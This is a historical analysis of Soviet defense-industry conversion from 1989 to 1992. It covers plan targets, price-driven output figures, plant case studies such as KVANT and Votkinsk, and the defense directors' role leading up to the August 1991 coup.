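Under the plans for 1990, konversiya would not yet save the treasury any money. Military spending was to fall by 6.4 billion rubles, while the state was to spend 9.6 billion on conversion: 4.4 billion on investment, 4.9 billion on research and 0.3 billion to support wages. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Announce 8% Cut in Military Spending* reports a Soviet general as saying that the defense budget did not include the cost of converting factories. Together, the defense budget and conversion spending planned for 1990 therefore exceeded the whole defense budget for 1989. The military effort did not necessarily grow, because part of the conversion money went to civilian work and the state presumably spent something on conversion in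 1989 as well.

### Targets and results by the end of 1990

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defense enterprises taking part | More than 400 | 300 in 1989, about 400 in 1990 |
| Defense-ministry plants converted completely | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| Designated civilian products | 120 | 23 in production |
| Value of consumer goods | Up 36% in 1990 | Up 25% in the first nine months |

The State Program provided for complete conversion at only six plants under the defense ministries and 34 under civilian ones. Nearly all the others were supposed to keep making weapons while producing more civilian goods. Five or six plants out of 400 converted completely, so the industry did roughly what the planners wanted here, and the plan explains the low number.

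The 23 products are better evidence of a shortfall, although some of the 120 may not have been due until later in the program. Command Economies Research adds that the products already in production were markedly inferior to foreign equivalents.

Consumer goods did better. The defense industry produced 29 billion rubles' worth in 1989, and its target for 1990 was 39.5 billion. If the nine-month growth rate of 25 percent had held for the whole year, output would have reached about 36 billion, below the target but still impressive in an economy with so many shortages. Production of all Soviet consumer durables rose by only 13 percent over the same nine months.

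Most of the workers who lost their jobs to conversion stayed in the defense industry. As plants lost orders in 1989 and 1990, conversion eliminated the jobs of about 410,000 people, and 310,000 of them found other work within the sector.

Officials also measured progress by the share of civilian goods in the industry's total output, which was about 40 percent when the program began. When Alexander finished his research, the target was 50 percent by 1991 and 60 percent by 1995. By July 1990 Baklanov was promising 60 percent in 1991 and 65 percent in 1995.

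This share is easy to misread because it rises when military output falls, even if civilian output doesn't grow. For example, if a plant makes 60 units of weapons and 40 of civilian goods, cutting weapons by 20 percent, to 48 units, raises the civilian share to about 45 percent. Using the same starting figures, Alexander calculated that with weapons at 48, civilian output would have to grow 10.3 percent a year to reach 72 and meet the 60 percent target. He expected the industry to miss the target unless the government cut weapons further, because a ruble of lost military production was unlikely to become a full ruble of civilian goods. Baklanov's 65 percent would have required civilian output to more than double.

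### Rubles and television sets

The 25 percent growth in consumer goods was measured by value. The Soviet statistical office also counted the number of goods produced, and most of those growth figures were lower.

| Product | Growth in number made, first nine months of 1990 |
|---|---|
| All televisions | 7% |
| Color televisions | 15% |
| Radios | 8% |
| Tape recorders | 9% |
| Washing machines | 18% |
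| Sewing machines | 17% |
| Refrigerators | 0% |

Output of video recorders grew 3.6 times and output of radios with built-in tape or record players grew by 26 percent, but every other product in the table grew more slowly than the 25 percent reported for value. Command Economies Research attributes most of the difference to higher prices, but some of it must have come from better products. Output of color televisions grew about twice as fast as that of televisions overall, so the average set was worth more even without price increases.

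The targets for 1995 have the same problem. Planners wanted the value of consumer goods to rise from 29 billion rubles in 1989, or 39.5 billion in 1990, to 71–72 billion in 1995. They expected the number of color televisions to rise by 60 percent, radios by 20 percent and tape recorders by 4 percent. Command Economies Research does not give a base year for these increases. Elsewhere it describes color television production rising from 26 to 40 per thousand people over 1991–95, which suggests that at least the television increase is measured from 1990.

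To show how much prices might matter, the table gives what the industry's consumer goods would have been worth in 1995, in billions of rubles, if output of all these goods had grown at the same rate as one of these products and prices had stayed the same.

| If everything grew as fast as | Starting from 29 in 1989 | Starting from 39.5 in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Color televisions (60%) | 46 | 63 |
| Radios (20%) | 35 | 47 |
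| Tape recorders (4%) | 30 | 41 |

None of these figures reaches the planned 71 billion rubles, so the rest had to come from higher prices, better models or products that grew faster. Growth at the rate of color televisions accounts for most of the planned total if the base year is 1990, but leaves 25 billion rubles unexplained if it is 1989. Growth at the rate of tape recorders leaves a large gap with either base year.

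An agricultural pump shows how higher prices could produce this kind of growth. A civilian plant used to charge 180 rubles for the pump, and a defense plant charged 3,412, about 19 times as much. To fill an order for a million rubles' worth of pumps, a plant would have to make more than 5,500 at the civilian price but only 293 at the defense price. Its ministry would report the same output in rubles either way, even though farms would get over 5,000 fewer pumps at the defense price.

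The pump, which was farm equipment rather than a consumer good, is an extreme case. The price of a set of butter-making equipment rose from 90,400 to 160,000 rubles, and that of a bottle-washing machine from 11,300 to 50,000. Critics picked striking examples, and the defense plants' versions may have been better made, but a buyer who needed an ordinary pump gained little from one that cost 19 times as much.

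The program's drafters accepted that prices would rise and said that quality would improve. Command Economies Research was skeptical about quality, because much of the improvement meant bringing defective goods up to a normal standard. It also tried to adjust the planned growth of 80 percent between 1990 and 1995 for price increases. With a price rise of 25 percent, the plan would yield 44 percent more goods (1.8 / 1.25 = 1.44).

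The division may understate the planned real growth. Command Economies Research also describes the 25 percent as the share of the growth that came from higher prices. On that reading, prices would account for 20 points of the 80 percent increase, leaving 60 percent more goods. Command Economies Research gives real growth of 50 percent for all the industry's civilian products, including machinery. The planned increase in actual goods was therefore probably between 44 and 60 percent, which was still a lot to expect from an industry with unreliable suppliers.

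Konversiya did not account for all of that either. The industry had been making more consumer goods for years, and Command Economies Research assumed that production would have grown by about 3 percent a year anyway. On its lower estimate, this leaves 24 percent for conversion, or 9.5 billion rubles' worth of extra goods in 1995. It calculated that the supply of goods for the average Soviet consumer would rise by just 2.2 percent.

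Higher prices also weakened the case for building new civilian capacity inside the defense industry. If the higher prices did not reflect better quality, each ruble spent on that capacity would yield about 80 kopecks of output instead of one ruble. Civilian machine-building already matched the 80-kopeck yield.

### What remained by November 1992

By late 1992 Russia had inherited much of the Soviet defense industry. Glyibin, who now headed the conversion department of Russia's industry ministry, admitted to The Christian Science Monitor that the government had effectively shelved the Soviet plan, which would have converted some 500 factories. He was writing a new plan.

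Russian officials said that orders for military equipment had fallen by about 60 percent that year. At one plant near Moscow that made mines and artillery shells, they fell by 86 percent. Only one of four shipyards that built nuclear submarines was still working. The overall fall was about three times the 19.5 percent cut in arms production that Gorbachev had announced. It came under a government that was trying to control its deficit and had no conversion plan in operation.

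Mikhail Malei, President Boris Yeltsin's adviser on conversion, called the Gorbachev plan "brilliant" but said Gorbachev had forgotten to say where the money would come from. That is a little unfair, since the program did name its sources of money, though they were probably too small. Malei thought a serious effort would cost $10 billion a year for 15 years. Acting Prime Minister Yegor Gaidar said Russia had allocated 124 billion rubles to conversion in 1992, including 77 billion in long-term credits. Because of inflation that year, this figure can't be compared with the 40 billion rubles of 1990.

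The Monitor put civilian goods at about 40 percent of the output of Russian defense plants, almost the same as the Soviet figure for 1988. If the plants had kept making as many civilian goods as before, a 60 percent fall in arms orders should have pushed the civilian share above 60 percent. Either their civilian production had also collapsed, or officials were still repeating an old number. Meanwhile, the government had decided to stop cutting arms orders, and its draft budget for 1993 increased them by 10 percent.

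## Why konversiya fell short

People who studied konversiya at the time disagreed about why it failed, and the failure alone doesn't prove that anyone sabotaged it. Some thought the industry had accepted the policy in public while keeping everything it needed to go back to making weapons. Others blamed planners, who told plants what to make without checking whether they had the right equipment or whether anyone needed the product. A third explanation was that very few weapons plants could have supported themselves by making civilian goods in a collapsing economy. Command Economies Research used all three explanations. The explanations are hard to separate because the industry wanted to keep its plants and also helped write the plans, and both affected what civilian goods cost to make.

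### Keeping the way back open

Defense managers had good reasons to welcome konversiya in public. A director who criticized it risked dismissal, and Command Economies Research thought the industry's leaders hoped it would bring them new investment. They were fairly open about what they wanted to keep. Belousov, the VPK chairman, said in 1989 that the government was carrying out conversion so as to ensure "maximum preservation of the productive capacities of defense enterprises". In September 1990, 46 directors of large defense plants published a letter asking the state to keep allocating their supplies centrally and paying for their research.

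They wanted conversion to be reversible, which meant keeping the plant, staff and equipment needed to resume military production. This was expensive because a plant that stopped making a weapon usually kept the production line, both on the shop floor and in its accounts, and went on paying depreciation for it. The plant had to recover that money from whatever it still sold, so a family that bought a washing machine from a missile plant might be helping to pay for unused missile machinery. The director of the Khrunichev rocket plant in Moscow complained about this, and a sociological study of a machine-building plant in Ioshkar-Ola described the same problem. Command Economies Research described it as typical.

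The ministries also spread the cuts in orders across many plants instead of closing a few. Suppose two plants each make 100 missiles a year, and each has a million rubles in fixed costs, such as heating, guards and managers. The state then halves its total order. If one plant closes, the other still makes 100 missiles, and each missile carries 10,000 rubles of fixed costs. If both plants stay open and make 50, each missile carries 20,000 rubles, and neither plant has an empty workshop to convert. Overhead per weapon rose in the same way at Soviet plants, which charged part of the increase to their civilian goods.

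The 1990 plan called for about half of all defense enterprises to cut military output by more than 20 percent, but for very few to stop it altogether. The program's metal requirements also suggest that military production would keep most of its resources. Arms output was due to fall by about a fifth, but chapters of Command Economies Research's study differ on whether military demand for metal would dip slightly or rise by 7 or 8 percent.

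In July 1990 *Literaturnaya Gazeta* satirized konversiya with a spoof report by Viktor Smirnov about a defense plant that had designed an electronic washing machine. The machine could clear a path through a minefield, but buyers had to knock down the walls of a three-room apartment to install it, and its gun barrel stuck out of the window.

The industry wasn't alone in wanting conversion to be reversible. Defense Minister Yazov said in February 1991 that the armed forces could manage for three or four years without new tanks, but he worried that by the time they needed some, the workers would have left and the plant would have retooled. Gorbachev had said in May 1990 that he disagreed with people who thought conversion would go faster without the defense ministries. Even the 500-Day Plan, the market program that many defense managers fought, would have mothballed production lines with unique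 equipment and kept subsidizing some weapons research. The industry was hardly defying the state by keeping its machinery, since both Gorbachev and the military, its main customer, approved.

The defense industry also kept less of its military capacity than it had hoped. Workers who moved to civilian production often lost bonuses, seniority that counted toward their pensions, or a place in the queue for an apartment. Many of the best workers left for cooperatives, the small private firms that had begun to appear under Gorbachev. As a result, some plants were paying to keep military production lines while losing the people who knew how to run them.

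### Products chosen from above

The planning system took little account of what each plant was equipped to make. Civilian ministries sent their orders to the State Committee for Science and Technology, which analyzed them. The VPK then trimmed the list, and the defense ministries turned what was left into targets for their plants. Moscow also set the costs, subcontractors and delivery dates. The plants knew their machinery and staff best, but they had little say in these decisions and little to gain from doing the job well.

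Alexander describes konversiya as a campaign, the Soviet habit of attacking a problem with a burst of orders and resources. In his view, it lacked both the coordination of a proper central plan and the price reform and profit incentives that might have made up for poor coordination. Regional party committees added their own demands, pushing plants to make consumer goods they were often ill-suited to produce. Some research institutes, which had experimental workshops rather than full production lines, received orders for mass production and filled them at high cost.

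Plants could also make poor choices on their own. In the Sverdlovsk region, three defense enterprises noticed a shortage of washing machines and all began making them without consulting each other. Each planned to produce between 120,000 and 250,000 a year. Uralmashzavod, a large machine-building plant, already made half a million a year and intended to double that. Together, the four plants would have added between 860,000 and 1.25 million machines a year.

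Command Economies Research forecast that this could lead to overproduction, but with so many Soviet households waiting for appliances, the plants might have sold everything they made. The waste in production was more certain, because each of the three newcomers had to learn the same trade from scratch. Another Sverdlovsk enterprise, an engineering design office, decided to design its own vacuum cleaner, although it could more easily have bought the drawings for a fairly good model that another local enterprise already made.

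Plants also had very little time to prepare, because the cuts came before the plan. A plant in a market economy normally needs about two years just to draw up a conversion plan, according to Command Economies Research. TsAGI, the country's main aviation research institute, twice lost large amounts of funding without warning in a short period. It borrowed many millions of rubles and stopped paying its suppliers.

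The VPK and the ministries had helped write the program, so the industry was responsible for some of this bad planning, but it is hard to see what it could have gained from duplicate washing machines. The VPK and the ministries seem to have run civilian production the way they had always run weapons production. That method had worked tolerably well for weapons because military representatives at the plants looked after the customer's interests, but shoppers had no such representatives.

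### Why civilian goods lost money

The Votkinsk plant, which had made the SS-20 missiles that Gorbachev gave up in the INF Treaty, turned to baby carriages and washing machines. These earned so much less that the plant needed a state subsidy to make them. In Udmurtia, the region around Votkinsk, industrial output fell by about a billion rubles as military orders declined. Planners there expected conversion to add only 54 million rubles' worth of consumer goods in 1990, or roughly one ruble for every twenty lost. The figure was supposed to reach almost half a billion by the end of 1995.

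The broadest evidence comes from a study of 30 defense plants in the Sverdlovsk region in 1989 and 1990, which found that growth in civilian production would not make up for the lost weapons orders. The plants lost 122 million rubles over their first two years of conversion, or about two million per plant per year. If they were similar in size to the Kommunar plant in Kharkov, which had an annual output of around 200 million rubles, their losses were only about one percent of output. But machine-building plants normally made a profit of around 15 percent, and these plants still had to pay almost as much in wages as before.

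A product that loses money in its first two years may still become profitable. The defense ministries regarded subsidies for new civilian goods as temporary support while plants learned to make them. Command Economies Research doubted that the ministries could keep up the subsidies for long, and reported that plants in the neighboring Chelyabinsk region were also losing their profits.

The agricultural pump cost 19 times as much when a defense plant made it. If plants could charge such prices and still earn less than they had on weapons, their costs must have been very high. They used precision machines, expensive materials and highly skilled workers to make simple goods. They also had to pay for idle production lines and for the overhead that came with smaller military orders. Some unknown part of the 122 million rubles was therefore the cost of reversibility, and we can't tell from the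 Sverdlovsk study how the same plants would have done without it.

Supply problems also held back konversiya, and the defense industry did little to cause them. A combat aircraft factory relied on more than 100 suppliers, and production of short- and medium-range missiles depended on 200 to 400. A plant that changed its product had to find new suppliers just as the central supply system was breaking down. The Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant chose to use its converted capacity for mini-tractors, which almost any Soviet farmer or gardener would have bought. It missed its 1990 target because suppliers refused its orders for engines and other parts. At the beginning of 1991, Soviet enterprises had signed only 60 percent of their supply contracts for the year, down from nearly all of them a year earlier.

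The machinery was often unsuitable for civilian production. A machine tool designed to make tank turrets has few other uses, and the industry had built entire plants around such equipment. V. Protasov, a defense manager, estimated in 1990 that only 3 to 4 percent of fixed assets could be switched to consumer goods, which would add between 1.8 and 7 billion rubles to output. This is only one manager's estimate, and a low figure suited anyone who wanted to keep expectations down. Planners were more hopeful and expected retooled military lines to produce an extra 13.4 billion rubles' worth of civilian goods by 1995, but that figure included machinery as well as consumer goods, and presumably some price increases. Even if Protasov's percentage was too low by a factor of three, about nine-tenths of the assets still could not have been switched to consumer goods.

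More advanced products might have suited the plants better, but they were hard to sell. Aircraft manufacturers hoped to export airliners, yet even the Soviet airline preferred Boeings. The state also took almost all the hard currency aircraft plants earned, which left them little to spend on winning foreign customers.

### Compensation or the market

Defense managers thought the state should pay for the losses because it had caused them. A. Kiselev, the director of the Khrunichev plant, said in December 1990 that a plant closure in the Proton rocket program had left 30 million rubles' worth of work unfinished, and that someone would have to pay fines for it. He wanted the state to exempt converting enterprises from tax on their profits for several years. Managers also wanted guaranteed materials for their new products.

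A draft law on conversion would have met some of the managers' demands. It offered plants tax relief and easier credit, on the principle that conversion should not leave an enterprise worse off, and it would have topped up displaced workers' wages to their old average for a year. The managers' case was fair up to a point, because most of them had not chosen to lose their defense orders. But full compensation would have given plants less reason to look for goods that people wanted, and the government was too deep in debt to pay for it.

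Liberal economists thought giving the defense ministries more money would only keep the wrong people in charge. Some compared the plants' civilian output to the goods a serf owed his lord, an obligation to meet before returning to the real work of making weapons. They wanted the government to transfer plants to the civilian economy, pay for retraining, and let market demand determine what the plants made. They favored this partly because it would have made conversion much harder to undo.

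Yuri Yaremenko and his two colleagues, who had recalculated the share of arms in machine-building output, made the most detailed proposal. They would have removed every electronics and radio plant from the defense industry, along with most of the missile plants and at least 70 percent of the research and design organizations. Only the most specialized 20 to 30 percent of the plants would have stayed. Employees could have leased the others or turned them into joint-stock companies. Plants undergoing extensive conversion would have paid nothing to the state budget until three years after they finished, which was fairly close to what Kiselev was asking for. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should own the plants and whether anyone should be able to return them to weapons production.

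The liberals' plan was weak because it relied on a market the Soviet Union didn't yet have. Command Economies Research favored letting plants choose their own products, but admitted that this could work only once the country had overcome its massive shortages. If the government had freed the Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant in 1990, the plant would still have needed engines from suppliers who wouldn't sell them. A new owner could have scrapped the idle military equipment to stop paying for it, but couldn't have used it to make refrigerators.

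### A plant that converted early

A determined director could shift a plant toward civilian production, as happened at KVANT in Novgorod, which made radar systems under the Ministry of the Radio Industry. Its director, Alexander Tsvetkov, said he had expected trouble ever since Gorbachev went to Reykjavik in 1986, and he did not wait for orders to convert. In three years he raised the ruble value of KVANT's civilian output by three and a half times, reversing the civilian and military shares of the plant's production. The civilian goods were mostly color televisions, audio cassettes and parabolic antennas.

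The plant's radar engineers already knew a good deal about electronics, which presumably helped. Supplies may have mattered even more. The state supply system provided only 30 to 40 percent of the materials KVANT needed for a state order, a compulsory contract that was supposed to have first claim on materials. Tsvetkov found the rest through personal contacts and a joint venture with Polish competitors. He opened 14 purchasing points around the Soviet Union, and found that buying parts from Singapore for hard currency could be easier than bribing a Soviet supplier and hoping the parts would arrive.

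Tsvetkov complained that his ministry gave him no help with supplies, but the ministry doesn't seem to have stopped him from converting either. Other state bodies caused him more trouble. The chemical export agency refused to let KVANT buy a type of polyurethane it badly needed from a willing seller in the Novgorod region, and production kept stopping. KVANT's employees had already bought 700,000 rubles' worth of shares in the plant when the government banned the privatization of military enterprises.

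KVANT's case counts against the view that the ministries could keep any plant from converting. But we can't infer from one electronics plant what a munitions plant might have done. Command Economies Research based its account on what KVANT's staff said in September 1991, a month after the coup, when a director had good reason to present himself as a reformer. The growth in output is also measured in rubles, so higher prices account for some of it.

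The Institute for Single Crystals in Kharkov, which made optical detectors for the nuclear and space industries, went through a similar change under a director who didn't want it. Military work fell from 80 percent of its production to 20 percent in three years. The director, Vladimir Seminozhenko, said he would have liked more military contracts because "these are the only contracts which are profitable". But he helped set up about ten small firms, which developed products that Soviet shops lacked, such as paints and dyes. Tsvetkov and Seminozhenko had very different attitudes to conversion, but both had technical staff whose skills were useful outside the weapons business, and this may have mattered more than the directors' attitudes.

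### After the ministries

The Russian government abolished the VPK and the Soviet defense ministries as of 1 January 1992, and military orders collapsed. If the ministries had been the main obstacle, conversion should have sped up.

Some plants did convert to civilian production. Kuznetsov, in *The Impact of the Military-Industrial Complex on the Emerging Russian Development Strategy*, describes an electronic components plant in Vyborg that employed more than 4,000 people. Military goods fell from 85 percent of its output in the middle of 1991 to 30 percent in February 1992 and 5 percent in November 1993. Its civilian production very likely increased over this period. If the plant had only lost weapons orders, without making more civilian goods, its total output would have fallen by more than 80 percent, but employment fell by half. Kuznetsov also reports fast-growing exports of components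 to Finnish, German and French manufacturers.

The plant's managers knew that their exports depended on a very cheap ruble, and they planned to move into farm machinery for the home market once it recovered. Kuznetsov, who took part in downsizing the industry between 1992 and early 1994, found enormous differences between plants. He thought many defense managers were brilliant entrepreneurs and that others needed replacing. Some of the good ones had learned to improvise by making up for constant shortages on complicated weapons programs. After 1991 they found money and materials through contacts in the defense industry, because Russia had no proper institutions for judging whether a plant was a good risk. These connections, which liberal critics had wanted to break up, could help a plant survive in the market.

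Despite such successes, Kuznetsov called the direct conversion of particular plants and their workforces a "chimera". He expected the industry to shut down more production lines than it converted.

Removing the ministries was not enough to make konversiya succeed, but the poor results after 1991 don't show that the ministries had been harmless. Russia's economy was shrinking by 20 percent or more while its government freed prices and restricted the money supply. Even healthy civilian firms had trouble finding customers. New borders also cut across old supply links. In 1991 KVANT and Kommunar had both found that their television production depended on one component from a single factory in Armenia, which was on strike.

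The ministries had not disappeared completely. Before its abolition, the Ministry of General Machine Building had created several corporations, run by councils of plant directors, to coordinate orders and supplies much as the ministry had done. The Ministry of Shipbuilding was due to become a department of Russia's industry ministry, with 120 employees instead of 1,200. Plants also inherited idle equipment and unfinished buildings from Soviet conversion. Decisions a ministry made in 1990 could therefore still have been partly responsible for a plant's failure in 1993.

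Goldman and Kapstein argue in *Economic Conversion in Perspective* that converting individual weapons plants has usually failed in the West as well. During the Second World War, the American government sent teams of engineers to study what defense plants could make in peacetime. By 1949 it had abandoned their plans, and many wartime firms had gone out of business. After the wars in Korea and Vietnam, American defense companies tried new businesses, including buses and bathtubs, but gave up most of them within five years.

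France tried to convert naval shipyards after the Algerian War. The yards in Brittany looked technically easier to convert, but those on the Mediterranean did better because the economy around them was growing. Some Mediterranean yards became marinas or repaired yachts, and some of their workers found jobs in tourism. Brittany's economy was in a slump, and its conversion program failed even though the government spent much more than it had planned.

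Goldman and Kapstein conclude that conversion works mainly when workers and capital move into growing businesses, and only rarely when a weapons plant switches to civilian products. This was discouraging for Russia, where few businesses were growing and workers often couldn't move to another city for lack of housing. The American defense companies that failed to convert had no Soviet-style ministry above them, so conversion can fail without a ministry protecting its territory.

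### How much was resistance?

Most of the shortfall in civilian goods would probably have happened even if every defense minister had wanted to produce only civilian goods. The ministers could not have made specialized machinery much more useful for civilian production, and they had little control over the collapse of the supply system. Keeping plants able to return to military production made civilian goods more expensive, perhaps much more so at some plants. But even without that constraint, the Votkinsk plant would have earned less from baby carriages than from missiles.

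The industry's wish to preserve itself did more damage by keeping people and money where they were. Nearly a fifth of defense enterprises made only civilian goods, so the government could have transferred them without affecting weapons production, but they stayed under the defense ministries. Most of the State Program's investment and most of the displaced workers also stayed inside the industry. Housing shortages and the fear of unemployment explain some of this, but they don't explain why factories that made only civilian goods, such as televisions, had to stay under the defense ministries.

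"Resistance" may be too strong a word even for the ministers' role in konversiya. There is little sign that they refused to convert plants when Gorbachev ordered it. They had considerable influence over the program, which they helped write in a form they found acceptable. Gorbachev agreed to it, partly because he shared their wish to keep the country's military capacity.

The biggest uncertainty in this judgment is how much damage reversibility did. The accounts of the 30 Sverdlovsk plants might reduce it, if they recorded depreciation on idle military equipment separately from the cost of making civilian goods. If idle equipment accounted for most of the 122 million rubles, the industry would deserve much more of the blame.

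## Defense managers in politics and the August 1991 coup

Plant directors, unlike the ministries that helped write the conversion program, had no seats on the VPK, and in 1989 they began to organize. On 16 November that year, 300 directors from about 100 regions met in Sverdlovsk and founded an association of state enterprises. They unanimously elected Aleksandr Tizyakov, head of the city's Kalinin weapons plant, as president. In August 1991 Tizyakov joined the committee that tried to depose Gorbachev, as did Oleg Baklanov, who had risen from the shop floor of a military plant to become a minister and then a party secretary.

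### The directors' association

The association began largely to help its members get supplies. Plant directors still found it easier to deal with a distant factory under their own ministry than with a neighbor under another one. According to Command Economies Research, members met regionally to trade transport and good materials, discuss the latest reforms, and decide how much help to give the collective farms. They also chose one director to speak for the rest on his next visit to the ministry. The ministries had little reason to object, since the association made up for some of their failures.

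Tizyakov was then 62. He had joined the army in 1943, worked as a mechanic and foreman, and served as the Kalinin plant's party secretary and chief engineer before becoming its general director in 1977. Vladimir Volkov, a former party secretary at the plant, thought glasnost, Gorbachev's loosening of censorship, had pushed Tizyakov into politics more than conversion had. He said the many articles about Stalin's crimes had shocked Tizyakov, who believed such things were best kept from the public. Volkov was speaking on 30 August 1991, nine days after the coup collapsed, when Tizyakov's former colleagues had good reason to portray him as out of date.

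At first the association supported the government, and it was the first to applaud when Prime Minister Ryzhkov adopted a transition to the market as official policy in March 1990. In July about 1,200 directors and local officials gathered in Sverdlovsk to discuss the transition, with their own proposals for the government. They had invited Leonid Abalkin and Abel Aganbegyan, two prominent reform economists, and members of the Supreme Soviet, but none came, which many of the directors took as an insult. Soon afterwards, though, Tizyakov joined Aganbegyan's working group on economic reform.

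### The 46 directors and the 500-Day Plan

On 6 September 1990 *Pravda* published an open letter in which 46 directors of large defense plants asked for central supplies and state-funded research. They accepted that there had been a "relative thawing in the international climate", but complained that civilian authorities "at all levels" were interfering in their plants and that cooperatives were luring away skilled workers with higher pay. A recent antitrust decree also alarmed them. They said the breakdown of their old supply links had created a situation "slipping out of control". In the letter as Command Economies Research quotes it, the directors did not ask Gorbachev to withdraw from a treaty or restore the orders he had cut in 1989.

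They had good reason to worry about supplies that month, because Gorbachev was considering the 500-Day Plan. The plan, written by a group under the economist Stanislav Shatalin, would have let the Soviet republics decide which powers to give the central government. The defense ministries could hardly have run a national network of plants on those terms. The plan's section on conversion called for "demilitarization of the economy". For the first 18 months to two years, the government would have converted the industry mainly by moving workers and materials from weapons plants to civilian ones, a method that needed little new investment. It would also have taken some of the defense plants' stocks of materials.

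Gorbachev supported the plan in public and then dropped it. On 19 October 1990 the Supreme Soviet adopted a vaguer government program that kept a strong center. Georgy Arbatov blamed the defense industry for this in the Los Angeles Times, but he was giving his opinion and did not name a specific meeting.

Command Economies Research makes the claim more firmly. It reports that Tizyakov's association held a congress in Moscow in the fall of 1990, invited Gorbachev, and pressed him to abandon the plan, but it gives no exact date or source. *Coup d'Etat Represents Naked Interests* (Teague 1991) describes a stormy Kremlin meeting with Gorbachev in December 1990, at which Tizyakov spoke. Teague was an analyst at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

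| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1990 | The association meets in Sverdlovsk, and Tizyakov soon joins Aganbegyan's group |
| 6 September 1990 | *Pravda* publishes the letter from the 46 directors |
| 19 October 1990 | The Supreme Soviet adopts the government's program |
| Fall 1990, exact date unknown | The association holds its congress in Moscow |
| December 1990 | Tizyakov confronts Gorbachev in the Kremlin |

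The congress and the Kremlin meeting may well have been the same event. If so, the confrontation came at least six weeks after Gorbachev decided and can't have caused his decision. A separate congress in September or early October could have influenced it. Command Economies Research also mentions that defense directors were pressing Ryzhkov that fall to give up his own reforms, so some of their lobbying concerned the rival program.

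At the December meeting, Tizyakov told Gorbachev to slow down his economic reforms, which suggests that he had not just won the main argument about them. The government's program also had not given the directors everything they wanted. It kept only the plants "closely tied" to defense under central management, which implied that republics or other owners might get some of the rest.

The letter came early enough to influence Gorbachev, and so did Tizyakov's work with Aganbegyan, whose group was drafting an alternative to the 500-Day Plan. But Gorbachev had his own reasons for dropping a plan that would have let the republics decide how much power he kept. Ryzhkov, whose government had its own program to defend, opposed it too. The industry probably strengthened Gorbachev's doubts, but there is no good evidence that its pressure was decisive.

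### From lobbying to "A Word to the People"

Tizyakov went well beyond economic policy at the December meeting. According to Teague, he called on Gorbachev to declare a nationwide state of emergency and hand power to a "Committee of National Salvation". When Gorbachev tried to reply, the audience shouted him down.

Over the following months Tizyakov nevertheless kept lobbying in the usual way. Valentin Pavlov, who replaced Ryzhkov as prime minister in January 1991, wanted to merge the Ministry of the Aviation Industry with the Ministry of General Machine Building. The merger would have left their budgets unchanged but eliminated many administrative jobs, because each ministry had its own departments, research institutes and schools. Tizyakov and most of his members persuaded the government to delay it. He also negotiated more generous wage compensation when Pavlov raised prices.

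The evidence for the delayed merger comes from an interview with Leonid Ivashov, a Defense Ministry official, two weeks after the coup. If he was right, the delay was a modest bureaucratic victory, much like those the industry had won over particular weapons. The association could still get results from the central government as long as that government existed.

The directors had less influence over the Russian republic, and its leader, Boris Yeltsin, became their main political target. He had once been the party chief in Sverdlovsk, where he must have known many of them, but he kept urging Gorbachev to abolish Gosplan and the VPK. The directors had supported Ivan Silaev, a former aviation industry minister, when he sought office in the Russian government. But Silaev then supported Yeltsin and the 500-Day Plan, which the directors saw as a threat to their survival.

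On 9 June 1991, three days before the Russian presidential election, Yeltsin campaigned in Sverdlovsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Aims at Military-Industrial System* (1991) reports that he promised competitive bidding for military contracts. He said the Defense Ministry would have to pay all the costs, "down to the last cent", of any specialized plants it wanted to keep, such as the Ural Wagon Factory, the world's largest tank plant. He also signed a decree giving the region wide economic autonomy. Several large local enterprises, including the machine builder Uralmash and the world's largest titanium producer, were already moving from the central ministries to Russian control. Their managers may have acted out of conviction or simply because they expected Yeltsin to win.

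Tizyakov, by contrast, signed "A Word to the People", a manifesto published in the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* on 23 July. Vasily Starodubtsev, head of a conservative farm organization, the Peasants' Union, also signed it. Teague describes it as a call for a military coup and emergency rule. The manifesto was more emotional than practical. It lamented that the motherland was perishing and appealed for a patriotic movement to save it. Weapons orders and supplies for defense plants would not have suited such an appeal, so we can't judge from the manifesto how much Tizyakov still cared about them.

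### The Union Treaty and the July agreement

The immediate danger to the central government was a new Union Treaty, which would have given much of its power to the republics. In a March 1991 referendum, 76.4 percent of voters favored preserving the Soviet Union as a renewed federation, although six of the 15 republics boycotted the vote. Gorbachev then negotiated the treaty with the leaders of the other nine, mostly at his residence at Novo-Ogarevo, near Moscow. Drawing on memoirs, archives and interviews with party officials, Puchenkov (2019) finds in *Августовский путч 1991 г* that Gorbachev told the Central Committee almost nothing about the treaty. Aleksandr Dzasokhov, a member of the Politburo, saw the final draft only because Gorbachev's chief of staff, an old friend, showed it to him confidentially.

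On 29 July Gorbachev met privately with Yeltsin and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan. They agreed to begin signing the treaty on 20 August and discussed who would leave the government afterwards. *Кремлевский заговор* (1992), by Stepankov and Lisov, two of the prosecutors who investigated the coup, quotes Yeltsin's testimony about the meeting. He said a republican leader would replace Pavlov as prime minister, Yazov and Kryuchkov would also go, and 60 or 70 ministries would disappear. Puchenkov, citing Yeltsin's memoirs, adds Vice President Gennady Yanaev and Interior Minister Boris Pugo to the men Gorbachev promised to remove, and names Nazarbayev as the intended prime minister.

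During the conversation, Yeltsin said he felt that Kryuchkov could hear every word. The others joked about it and carried on, but the KGB was recording them. Yeltsin later wrote that the recording may have triggered the coup.

Three weeks later, eight men announced that they had taken power as the State Committee on the State of Emergency (GKChP). The table lists their posts, as given in The Christian Science Monitor's *Committee That Ousted Gorbachev* (1992), and shows which of them the July agreement would have removed.

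| Member | Post | Due to lose his post? |
|---|---|---|
| Gennady Yanaev | Vice president | Yes |
| Valentin Pavlov | Prime minister | Yes |
| Vladimir Kryuchkov | Chairman of the KGB | Yes |
| Dmitry Yazov | Defense minister | Yes |
| Boris Pugo | Interior minister | Yes |
| Oleg Baklanov | First deputy chairman of the Defense Council | Not named |
| Aleksandr Tizyakov | President of the Association of State Enterprises | Not named |
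| Vasily Starodubtsev | Chairman of the Peasants' Union | Not named |

Five of the eight therefore had a strong personal reason to stop the treaty if they knew what Gorbachev had promised, as Kryuchkov presumably did. Yeltsin is the source for all the names, and he had an obvious interest in making the plotters look like men protecting their jobs.

Tizyakov and Starodubtsev held no government posts that Gorbachev needed to discuss. Baklanov did, but neither version of the agreement mentions him. He still had reason to be alarmed if he heard about the agreement, because the government could hardly have abolished 60 or 70 ministries without affecting the nine he had supervised for years.

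### What Baklanov and Tizyakov did

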